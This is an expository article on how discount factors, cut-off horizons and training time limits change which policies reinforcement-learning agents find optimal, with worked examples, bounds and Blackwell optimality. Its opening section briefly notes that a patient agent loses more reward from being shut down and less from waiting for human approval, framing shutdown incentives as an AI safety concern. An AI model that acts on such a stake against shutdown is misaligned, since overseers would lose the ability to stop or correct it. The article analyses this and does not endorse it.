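# How discounting and horizon choices distort the long-run behaviour of learned agents

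## Discount factors, horizons and long-run objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. At each step, the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. Training gradually favours choices that lead to more reward, but "more" is ambiguous when rewards arrive at different times. For example, one course of action may yield a reward of 1 immediately and another a reward of 2 after a delay. Designers usually compare such options using a discount factor, written $\gamma$ (gamma), which reduces a reward's weight for every step of delay, or a cut-off horizon, after which rewards no longer count.

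A discount factor or a finite horizon can change which behaviour is best, and designers who want a system to behave well for years may not notice the change. This matters for AI safety because several behaviours that worry people depend on an agent's patience, or how much weight it gives to later rewards. An agent that is shut down loses all the reward it would have gone on to collect, but this loss is large only if it gives later rewards much weight. Waiting for human approval delays reward, and a patient agent loses less from the delay. A plan whose reward arrives a thousand steps from now is worth starting only if the agent gives some weight to rewards that distant.

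### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives $r_t = r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

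A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may choose at random with fixed probabilities, but this has no advantage in a finite MDP under discounted or average reward, because some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) relies on this classical result. With a cut-off horizon, one fixed action per state may not be optimal, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

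### Ways of adding up rewards

The most common objective is the expected value of the discounted return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent is myopic.

The return up to a cut-off horizon $H$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t.$$

With a finite horizon $H$, the objective is the unweighted sum of the first $H$ rewards. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this as a kind of discounting in which the weights drop to zero after a fixed step. Designers also combine a finite horizon with geometric discounting, multiplying each of the first $H$ rewards by $\gamma^t$.

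The average reward, or gain, of a policy drops the weights and divides by time:

$$g(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right].$$

It is the reward per step that the policy earns in the long run. (In some MDPs it differs between starting states; where it does not, one number describes the policy.) Nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects it, so a policy can waste its first million steps and still have the best possible average. The bias measures what the average leaves out:

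$$b(\pi,s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(r_t - g(\pi)\bigr) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

This is the total reward gained or lost, relative to the long-run average, by starting in state $s$. The limit exists in this form when the process does not cycle with a fixed period; otherwise, mathematicians average the partial sums.

Policy A runs a machine that earns 1 on every step. Policy B runs the same machine, but first spends five steps on needless set-up that earns nothing. Both have a long-run average reward of 1, but after 1,000 steps A has collected 1,000 and B 995. Their biases are 0 and −5. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) approximates the expected total after $T$ steps as a straight line, $gT + b$, where the slope $g$ is the average reward and the intercept $b$ is the bias. A policy with a higher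 average reward eventually overtakes one with a lower average, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves, and between policies with equal average reward, the one with the higher bias stays ahead. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) therefore uses bias to choose among such policies.

Discounted value contains both quantities. An expansion that goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell, and that Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out in full, gives

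$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + b(\pi,s) + (\text{an error that vanishes as } \gamma \to 1).$$

For policy B the exact discounted value is $\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 95.1, compared with 95 from the first two terms. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 5.9 compared with 5, so the error grows from 0.1% to about 15%. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the term with the average reward grows without limit while the bias stays constant. A sufficiently patient agent therefore ranks policies by long-run average reward and uses the bias to break ties. At low $\gamma$ the ranking can be different, which causes nearly all the problems in this subject.

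### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. An agent that receives a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same as if it counted that many rewards in full and ignored the rest.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of all weight |
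|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

When $\gamma$ is close to one, small changes in it greatly affect how much distant rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10,000 that arrives in 100 steps counts for less than a reward of 1 now; at 0.999, it counts for about 9,000. Rewards beyond the effective horizon also carry between 35% and 37% of the total weight in every row of the table. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ therefore does not behave like one that ignores all rewards after step 100, because a large enough reward at step 300 can still decide what the discounted agent does.

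### The discount factor as a chance of survival

There is a second way to read $\gamma$, without any preference for early reward. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability $\gamma$ and ends for good with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. The reward at step $t$ arrives only if the process has survived $t$ times in a row, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The expected undiscounted total is then

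$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(\text{still running at } t)\; \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \text{still running}] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid \text{still running}],$$

which is the discounted return of a process that never ends. The average number of steps before the end is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the effective horizon doubles as an expected lifetime. *Why wait?* (2026) draws the parallel with life-history theory in biology, where the chance of ending on any one step is a death rate.

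If the discount factor is interpreted as the probability of surviving each time step, it can be checked against how long a real system is expected to last. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Solving $\gamma^{175{,}200} = 0.7$ gives $\gamma \approx 0.999998$, which corresponds to an expected lifetime of about 56 years. With hourly decisions, the popular value of 0.99 would imply an expected lifetime of about four days.

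The equivalence holds only for expected reward, as *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) points out. The length of individual runs varies widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 100 steps around a mean of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. More seriously, Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the chance of ending must be the same in every state and after every action. A constant $\gamma$ can represent a robot being switched off at random, but if the robot's own conduct makes the switch-off more or less likely, the modeller has to include that possibility in the states and transitions of the MDP.

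### Why designers discount

Sometimes the designer really prefers earlier reward. Money received now can earn interest, and a discount factor of $\gamma$ corresponds to an interest rate of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ per step. Economists generally understand the factor in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the view to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single constant factor by assuming that people prefer a reward earlier to the same reward later, and that their preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates.

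In other problems the task may really end, and $\gamma$ records the risk.

Often, however, neither is true, and the discount is there because it makes the mathematics or the learning easier. Without it, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so they can't be ranked by total reward. Discounting keeps the sums finite and also speeds up computation. Value iteration, a basic method for solving MDPs, starts from a guess at the value of each state and corrects it in repeated passes. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 44 passes at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 at $\gamma = 0.99$. These match the numbers in the last column of the table because both come from solving $\gamma^n = 0.01$.

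Higher discount factors also require more data. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) establishes, up to constant factors, how many sample transitions a learner needs in the worst case if it draws the same number for every state and action. For a fixed error in value, the number is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. But values can be ten times larger at 0.99, and if the tolerated error grows in proportion, the number of samples rises only tenfold. Rewards far in the future are also noisy, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists lower variance among the standard motives for discounting. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that people lower it because neural networks then learn more stably, even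 when the objective includes no discounting.

Whether discounting distorts an agent's behaviour depends on the motive for using it. If $\gamma$ correctly represents a preference or a risk of ending, the discounted return is the true objective, and an agent that favours early rewards is doing what the designer wants. Distortion arises when $\gamma$ is used only for convenience, or when it misstates a real preference or risk. For example, an agent that acts once a day with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward a year away 2.6% of the weight of the same reward today. If the designer meant to match a 5% annual interest rate, discounting was justified, but this value of $\gamma$ is far too low.

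### Distortion relative to what?

A policy can be called distorted only relative to a stated long-run objective. Castro (2025) observes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that if one algorithm produces two policies under different discount factors, the discounted formalism does not determine which is better. Judging between them requires an outside standard, and this section uses three.

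Average reward suits tasks that go on indefinitely, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that average reward is the proper objective for such tasks, and that changing $\gamma$ in common algorithms changes the problem being solved. In any finite MDP, however, a discount factor close enough to one recovers a policy with the best average reward, which is the idea behind Blackwell optimality.

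Average reward is useless for comparing policies on tasks that end. All rewards after a game ends are zero, so every policy that finishes has a long-run average of zero. The natural standard is undiscounted total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t r_t]$, provided the sum is finite. *EVAL* (2025) describes discounting in many problems as a proxy for this quantity.

Some goals are not sums of anything. "Visit the charging dock again and again, and never enter the stairwell" is a condition on the agent's whole history, which a designer can write in linear temporal logic (LTL). The standard is then the satisfaction probability,

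$$\Pr_\pi(\text{the history meets the goal}),$$

the chance that the policy produces a history of the required kind. A discounted learner can pursue such a goal only through a substitute reward. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, the proof of optimality depends on choosing both the size of the reward and $\gamma$ so that more discounted reward goes with a higher satisfaction probability.

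### Training with one discount, judging by another

The $\gamma$ used to train an agent and the standard used to judge it are separate choices, and they usually differ in practice. On the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of Atari games, researchers train with $\gamma$ below one and then report the undiscounted score per game. Castro thinks this may be a reasonable test but wants papers to state both $\gamma_{\text{train}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) separates the two in its notation, writing $V_{\gamma_2}^{\pi_{\gamma_1}}$ for the value, at discount $\gamma_2$, of a policy learned at discount $\gamma_1$.

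The objective used to train an agent can differ widely from the one used to evaluate it. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, use the example of MuJoCo, a simulator for robot-control tasks, where the usual training discount is 0.99 and evaluation runs for 1,000 steps. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight in the discounted return but make up only a tenth of the evaluation run. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 would give even the last step a weight of about 0.37, but Tang and colleagues report that this rarely works well, possibly because the estimates become too noisy.

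A mismatch between the training and evaluation objectives can also be deliberate. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains language models with a discount, which leads them to write shorter chains of reasoning, but evaluates them by undiscounted accuracy. It sets $\gamma$ to the lowest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training problems.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that are part of the task from limits that exist only to restart training from varied situations. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible within a time limit, with the remaining time among its inputs, and it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. That behaviour is correct if only distance within the limit matters, but it is a failure if the robot is meant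 to keep moving. For the second case, they stopped treating the limit as the end of the task, and the algorithm added an estimate of the reward still to come from the robot's state at the cut-off. Trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

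## How a discount factor or a cut-off horizon changes the best policy

Suppose an agent runs a workshop with an old machine that earns a reward of 1 per step. At any time it can stop work and spend $d$ steps building a better machine. It earns nothing during those steps, then 2 per step forever. The long-run average reward is 1 if the agent keeps the old machine and 2 if it builds the new one, so building maximizes average reward however large $d$ is. With discounting or a cut-off horizon, the best choice depends on $d$.

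### How long a delay the agent accepts

Keeping the old machine has a discounted value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Building at once has a value of $2\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$, because the higher reward starts $d$ steps late. Building is therefore better only if

$$2\gamma^d > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > 2^{-1/d}.$$

For $d = 10$ the threshold is 0.933, and for $d = 100$ it is 0.9931. With a cut-off horizon $H$, the old machine earns $H$ and building earns $2(H-d)$, so building is better only if $H > 2d$, where $2d$ is the time the builder needs to catch up.

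An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ builds if the delay is 68 steps, but never builds if it is 69. At 69 steps the discounted value is 100 for not building and 99.97 for building, so the agent gives up half of its long-run reward for a discounted gain of 0.03%. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures how far ahead an agent looks by the number of steps after which half of the total discount weight remains. For a constant discount factor this is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, which comes to 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortest delay at which the agent in the workshop refuses to build.

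For a reward rate of $r_1$ now and a higher rate $r_2$ after $d$ steps, the same calculation gives

$$\gamma > \left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^{1/d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H > \frac{r_2}{r_2-r_1}\,d.$$

With a delay of 100 steps and a present rate of 1, the thresholds are:

| Later reward per step | γ must exceed | Effective horizon at that γ | Cut-off must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.99905 | 1,050 | 1,100 |
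| 2 | 0.9931 | 145 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 44 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 22 | 101 |

The smaller an improvement is, the longer an agent's horizon must be for the agent to wait for it. For example, an agent needs a horizon of over 1,000 steps to wait 100 steps for a permanent gain of 10%. Discounting and cut-offs differ most for large rewards, because a large enough reward can outweigh a discount, but no reward counts if it comes after the cut-off.

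A discount factor or a cut-off can favour the policy with the lower long-run reward even when no reward is delayed. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, compares a policy that earns more per step with one that earns less but receives a one-off payment at the start. If the rates are 1 and 0.99 and the payment is 5, the higher rate wins under discounting only if $0.01/(1-\gamma) > 5$, so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.998. With a cut-off, it wins only if $0.01H > 5$, so $H$ must exceed 500. The two thresholds match here because $\gamma = 0.998$ gives an effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, of 500 steps. Each pair of policies has its own threshold, but in any finite MDP some value of $\gamma$ is high enough for all of them.

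### Planning again at every step

Many planning programs have no fixed end date. At each step they find the best plan for the next $H$ steps, take its first action and then plan again from the new state, so the horizon keeps moving forward. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) calls this a lookahead policy.

Take $d = 100$ and $H = 150$. The planner compares 150 for keeping the old machine with $2 \times 50 = 100$ for building, and keeps it. On the next step the state and the horizon are the same, so it makes the same choice. The agent never builds, and the same happens for every $H$ below $2d$. After a million steps it has earned 1,000,000, whereas an agent that planned once for the whole million steps would start building immediately and earn 1,999,800. The moving-horizon agent would finish building if someone else did the first 26 steps, because with 74 steps left, building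 is worth $2 \times 76 = 152$, which exceeds 150.

The agent in this example sticks to one bad plan, but a moving horizon can also make an agent repeatedly abandon a good one. In an example of Hutter's, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is $(k-1)/k$ if it does so at step $k$. With $H = 2$, the best plan at step 3 is to wait and collect 3/4 at step 4 rather than 2/3 now. At step 4 the best plan is to wait for 4/5, and the same happens at every later step, so the agent never collects the reward. A constant discount factor doesn't cause such reversals, because the relative weight of two future steps stays the same as they come nearer. But it still limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Hutter notes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

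The usual fix is to add an estimate of the value of each plan's final state. If the estimate is close to the true value, the lookahead policy is close to optimal, even with a very short horizon. In the workshop, the correct estimate is the optimal bias, which is 0 with the new machine finished and $-2m$ with $m$ building steps to go. An agent that looks one step ahead then compares $1 - 2d$ for a step with the old machine and $0 - 2(d-1)$ for the first step of building. Building scores 1 higher, whatever the delay.

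### End effects

A fixed horizon can also make the best action depend on how many steps remain. Suppose the new machine is running and a buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 5 for it. With $n$ steps left, the machine will earn $2n$, so selling is best when two or fewer steps remain. A discounted agent without a cut-off would sell only if $5 > 2/(1-\gamma)$, which means $\gamma < 0.6$, and its decision would be the same whenever the offer came.

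If the offer stays open, selling early is a mistake even with two steps left. The best plan keeps the machine until the last step and then takes 5 instead of 2, which leaves the workshop empty for anyone who needs it later. The moving horizon that stopped the agent from building also happens to stop it from selling if it covers two or more steps, because the plan always puts the sale on its last step, which never arrives.

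Pardo and colleagues constructed a minimal example called the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and then −1 on every later step. If the task ends after $T$ steps, the best policy is to wait $T-1$ steps and then jump. A policy that doesn't depend on the time can't do this, and the best such policy is never to jump. In another of their tasks, a car behind slow traffic must reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% risk of a crash that ends the attempt. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to choose when to overtake based on the time and distance left.

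### Why long plans mostly look right

End effects may distort only a small part of a long plan. If the workshop's agent plans for 10,000 steps, with $d = 100$ and an open offer of 5, it builds for 100 steps, earns 2 per step for 9,899 steps and sells on the last. Economists and control theorists call this pattern a turnpike, after the American word for a toll motorway. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) compares the path of such a plan to a motorway with an entrance and an exit ramp.

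Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves a version of the turnpike theorem for undiscounted MDPs. Let $W_k(s)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect in $k$ steps from state $s$, so that one extra step adds $W_{k+1}(s) - W_k(s)$. If this increment becomes the same from every state as $k$ grows, then every decision in a long plan, except those in the last $K$ steps for some fixed $K$, belongs to a policy with the best average reward.

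The proof bounds the long-run loss of an agent that always follows the decision rule that is best with $k+1$ steps left. This loss is at most the difference between the largest and smallest increments. A finite MDP has finitely many such rules, so once that difference is smaller than the smallest positive loss, the loss must be zero.

This inequality applies to moving-horizon agents because they always use the rule for $H$ steps left. In the workshop with $d = 100$ and no buyer, the 150th step adds 1 with the old machine and 2 with the new one. The difference, 1, is exactly what the agent with $H = 150$ loses per step. From the 201st step on, each extra step adds 2 in every state, and the loss is zero.

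Piunovskiy shows that the condition holds if the best average reward is the same from every state and no average-optimal policy cycles with a fixed period. Cycles can break the result. Suppose a counter starts at a large number and the process stops when it falls below zero. Action A gives a reward of 2 and lowers the counter by 2. Action B gives 2.2 and lowers it by 2 or 3 with equal probability. A gives more reward per unit of the counter (1, against 0.88 for B), but B is the best action at every odd number, no matter how far away the end is. This is because A never changes an odd number into an even one, and using only A from an odd number wastes a unit at the end. Once the counter is even, A is best until it reaches zero, so the exception makes little difference to the total reward in this example.

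With discounting, the turnpike result needs no such condition, but it is weaker. Long plans then match the policy that is best for that discount factor, which may be the wrong one in the long run, so lengthening the horizon cannot correct for a low $\gamma$. If designers use both a cut-off and a discount, the agent builds only if $2\gamma^d > 1 + \gamma^H$, which is stricter than either test alone. For $d = 60$, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no cut-off builds, and so does an undiscounted agent with $H = 200$. An agent with both $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 200$ does not build, and would need a horizon of at least 235 to do so at that discount factor.

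### A limit on the long-run loss

How much average reward can a discounted agent lose in general? There is a simple answer for MDPs in which the best average reward, $g^*$, is the same from every starting state. It depends on the span of the optimal bias $h^*$, written $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, which is the difference between its largest and smallest values. The span is the biggest one-off advantage of starting in one state rather than another. If $\pi_\gamma$ is an optimal policy for discount factor $\gamma$, then

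$$g^* - g(\pi_\gamma) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*).$$

The first half of the proof shows that a policy $\pi^*$ with the best average reward and the best bias also has a high discounted value. Under this policy the expected reward in each state satisfies

$$r(s) = g^* + h^*(s) - \mathbb{E}[h^*(s') \mid s],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Substituting this into the discounted return and collecting terms gives

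$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) = \frac{g^*}{1-\gamma} + h^*(s) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[h^*(s_{t+1})].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so the last term is a weighted average of the bias in later states, which can exceed $h^*(s)$ by at most the span $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. The discounted value is therefore at least $g^*/(1-\gamma) - \mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ from every state, and since $\pi_\gamma$ is optimal for this $\gamma$, its value is at least as high. Boone proves the corresponding bound for any policy with a different argument, and *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses it for the optimal discounted value.

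The second half needs an identity. Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ in the long run. Averaged over these shares, its discounted value is

$$\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Naik and colleagues explain that if the first state comes from the policy's long-run distribution, every later state has the same distribution. The expected reward is therefore $g(\pi)$ on every step, and because the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the expected discounted return is $g(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, checks this identity on a random problem with costs in place of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, one policy spends 8.78% of its time in a state with a discounted cost of 186.33 and the rest in a state with a discounted cost of 182.32. The weighted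 average is 182.67, which is 100 times the long-run cost of 1.8267 per step.

Averaging the lower bound from the first half over the states that $\pi_\gamma$ visits gives $g(\pi_\gamma)/(1-\gamma) \ge g^*/(1-\gamma) - \mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the result.

In the workshop with $d = 100$, the bias is 0 with the new machine and −200 with the old one, so the span is 200. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the loss is 2 per step, and the true loss is 1. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound is 0.2. The loss from the old machine can only be 0 or 1, so a bound below 1 guarantees that the agent builds. The bound falls below 1 when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.995, which is slightly above the true threshold of 0.9931.

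*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) uses the identity to argue that a constant discount only rescales the average reward, so maximising discounted value or average reward gives the same policy. This is true of the discounted value averaged over each policy's own long-run states. But an agent that must choose now maximises value from its present state, and discounting can change which policy is best from there. With $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the averaged values are 10 for keeping the old machine and 20 for building a new one, because the builder's average counts only the time after the new machine is finished. From the old machine, where the agent has to decide, the values are 10 for keeping it and 7 for building.

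The condition on $g^*$ matters when a choice is irreversible. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 per step for ever or take 5 now and earn 0.9 per step for ever after. From each state, an optimal policy earns that state's best average reward at every step, so the span is 0 and the bound would allow no loss. At $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the agent takes the 5, for a discounted value of 13.1 instead of 10, and then earns 0.1 less per step than it could have. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) shows that a similar comparison still holds in the states that the discounted policy keeps returning to. In this example, the agent's only mistake is taking the 5, because 0.9 per step is the most it can earn afterwards. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) covers the general case with an additional factor for time spent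 in transient states.

Where the condition holds, designers can use the bound to choose $\gamma$. To lose at most 0.01 per step in the workshop with $d = 100$, it is enough to set $1-\gamma$ to 0.01/200, or $\gamma = 0.99995$. The span is usually unknown, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it is never larger than the MDP's diameter, the expected time to travel between the two states furthest apart by the fastest route. Zurek and Chen extend their worst-case sample count to average reward. They show that with a suitably tuned $\gamma$, a discounted method finds a nearly average-optimal policy with as few samples as possible, up to a constant factor, so a well-chosen discount factor is a good tool for maximising average reward.

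A similar bound holds for cut-offs. The best plan for $H$ steps earns at least $g^* - \mathrm{sp}(h^*)/H$ per step during those steps, which follows from an inequality that Boone proves for every policy. The bound does not cover later steps.

### Other ways of discounting

Hutter asked when discounting and averaging agree if the weights need not shrink by a constant factor. Let the reward at step $i$ have weight $\gamma_i$, with a finite sum, and define

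$$V_k = \frac{\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i r_i}{\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i}, \qquad U_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m r_i.$$

$V_k$ is the discounted average of rewards from step $k$ onwards, and $U_m$ is the plain average of the first $m$ rewards. Hutter proved that if the discount weights never increase and both averages converge, they converge to the same limit. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards, including ones that no finite MDP could produce.

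If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age $k$, convergence of the plain average reward guarantees that the discounted value converges too. If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, convergence of the discounted value guarantees that the plain average converges. Hutter measures the horizon here as $\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i/\gamma_k$, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every age when the discount factor is constant. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … then have a plain average that converges to 0.5, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value alternates forever between 0.526 and 0.474. For weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ the horizon is $k+1$, so both guarantees apply.

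Two measures can agree on the value of a reward sequence and still lead to different choices. An agent that keeps the old machine receives 1 on every step, which both measures value at 1 under any discount. A growing horizon changes the choice. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, when building takes $d$ steps, starting to build at step $j$ is worth $1 - 1/j + 2/(j+d)$, which is highest at about $j = 2.4d$. For $d = 100$, the agent works with the old machine for 240 steps and then builds. It eventually builds for any finite delay, but its behaviour depends on its age as well as on the state.

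### Time limits in training

Time limits meant only to restart training can also introduce a cut-off by accident. Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate $v(s)$ of a state's value towards a target, $r + \gamma v(s')$, which is called bootstrapping. When a task truly ends, no reward follows and the target is $r$ alone. If the software also uses $r$ alone as the target at a time-out, the algorithm learns to give no value to the rewards that could have followed.

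Consider the finished machine, which earns 2 per step and at $\gamma = 0.99$ has a value of 200. If each episode runs this machine for 100 steps and the agent can't see the clock, one target in 100 is just 2. The estimate then settles where

$$v = 2 + \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)v,$$

which gives 100.5, about half the true value. The time limit acts like an additional 1% chance of dying on every step. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 hardly helps: the true value rises to 2,000, but the learned one only to 182.

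Pardo and colleagues drew attention to this mistake in 2017, when it was common. Their repair, which kept the one-legged robot hopping, amounts to using the full target at time-outs as well. They trained agents in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one, using episodes of only three steps and a penalty of 1 per move. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the more valuable goal from anywhere, even when reaching it took longer than an episode. Bootstrapping also gave a large advantage in a simulated task of pushing a cube to a series of targets, where agents trained in episodes of 50 steps and were tested over 1,000.

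Standard software now makes this distinction. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the Gym toolkit that Pardo and colleagues used, reports whether an episode was "terminated" or "truncated", and learning algorithms can bootstrap after a truncation.

Bootstrapping works only if the estimates at the cut-off are reliable. If every episode in the workshop starts with the old machine and lasts 50 steps, an agent facing a 100-step delay never reaches the second half of the building work, so it cannot learn what the work leads to. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from widely varied states. Bootstrapping also removes only the distortion from the time limit, so an agent trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ and perfect estimates still does not build if the delay is 69 steps or more.

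## Policies that stay optimal as the discount factor approaches one

With a 10-step delay, the agent in the workshop builds the better machine if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.933, and no further increase changes its mind. In 1962 Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a policy of this kind, which is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to one. Formally, a policy $\pi$ is Blackwell optimal if there is some $\gamma_0 < 1$ such that

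$$V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) \ge V_\gamma^{\pi'}(s) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi', \text{ every state } s \text{ and every } \gamma \text{ with } \gamma_0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Blackwell wanted to solve problems without discounting. He calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" and treats it as a limit of discounted ones, in a passage reproduced by the online archive Celebratio Mathematica. His definition helps designers who have no natural discount factor, because people who disagree about the exact value of $\gamma$ can still agree on the policy if all the values they choose are high enough.

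### Why such a policy exists

The proof starts from how a policy's value depends on $\gamma$. If a policy has expected rewards $r$ and transition matrix $P$, its values satisfy $V = r + \gamma P V$, or $(I - \gamma P)V = r$. With $n$ states, this is a system of $n$ linear equations. Cramer's rule gives the solution as

$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{\det(A_s)}{\det(A)}, \qquad A = I - \gamma P,$$

where $A_s$ is the matrix $A$ with the column for state $s$ replaced by $r$. The entries of both matrices are constant or linear in $\gamma$, so both determinants are polynomials in $\gamma$. The value of a policy in any state is therefore a ratio of two polynomials.

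For example, suppose a machine earns 1 on each step while it runs and nothing while it is broken. A running machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and repairs succeed with probability 0.5 per step. Then

$$\det(A) = (1-0.9\gamma)(1-0.5\gamma) - 0.05\gamma^2 = (1-\gamma)(1-0.4\gamma),$$

$$V_\gamma(\text{running}) = \frac{1-0.5\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.4\gamma)}.$$

Maintenance costs 0.05 per running step and halves the chance of a breakdown. The value with maintenance is

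$$\frac{0.95\,(1-0.5\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.45\gamma)}.$$

The two values are equal when $0.95(1-0.4\gamma) = 1-0.45\gamma$, which gives $\gamma = 5/7$, or about 0.714. Above that, maintenance is better.

If two policies' values in a given state differ at any discount factor, they are equal at only finitely many. The difference between the values is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and a numerator that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this numerator has degree at most $2n-1$ and always has a root at $\gamma = 1$, so the values can cross at most $2n-2$ times below one.

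A finite MDP also has finitely many policies that fix one action per state. For every pair of these policies and every state, list the discount factors below one at which the two values cross. The list is finite, so its largest entry, $\bar\gamma$, is below one. Suppose a policy is optimal at some discount factor above $\bar\gamma$. For another policy to have a higher value at a larger $\gamma$, their values would have to cross, and no crossings remain. The first policy therefore stays optimal for every larger discount factor below one.

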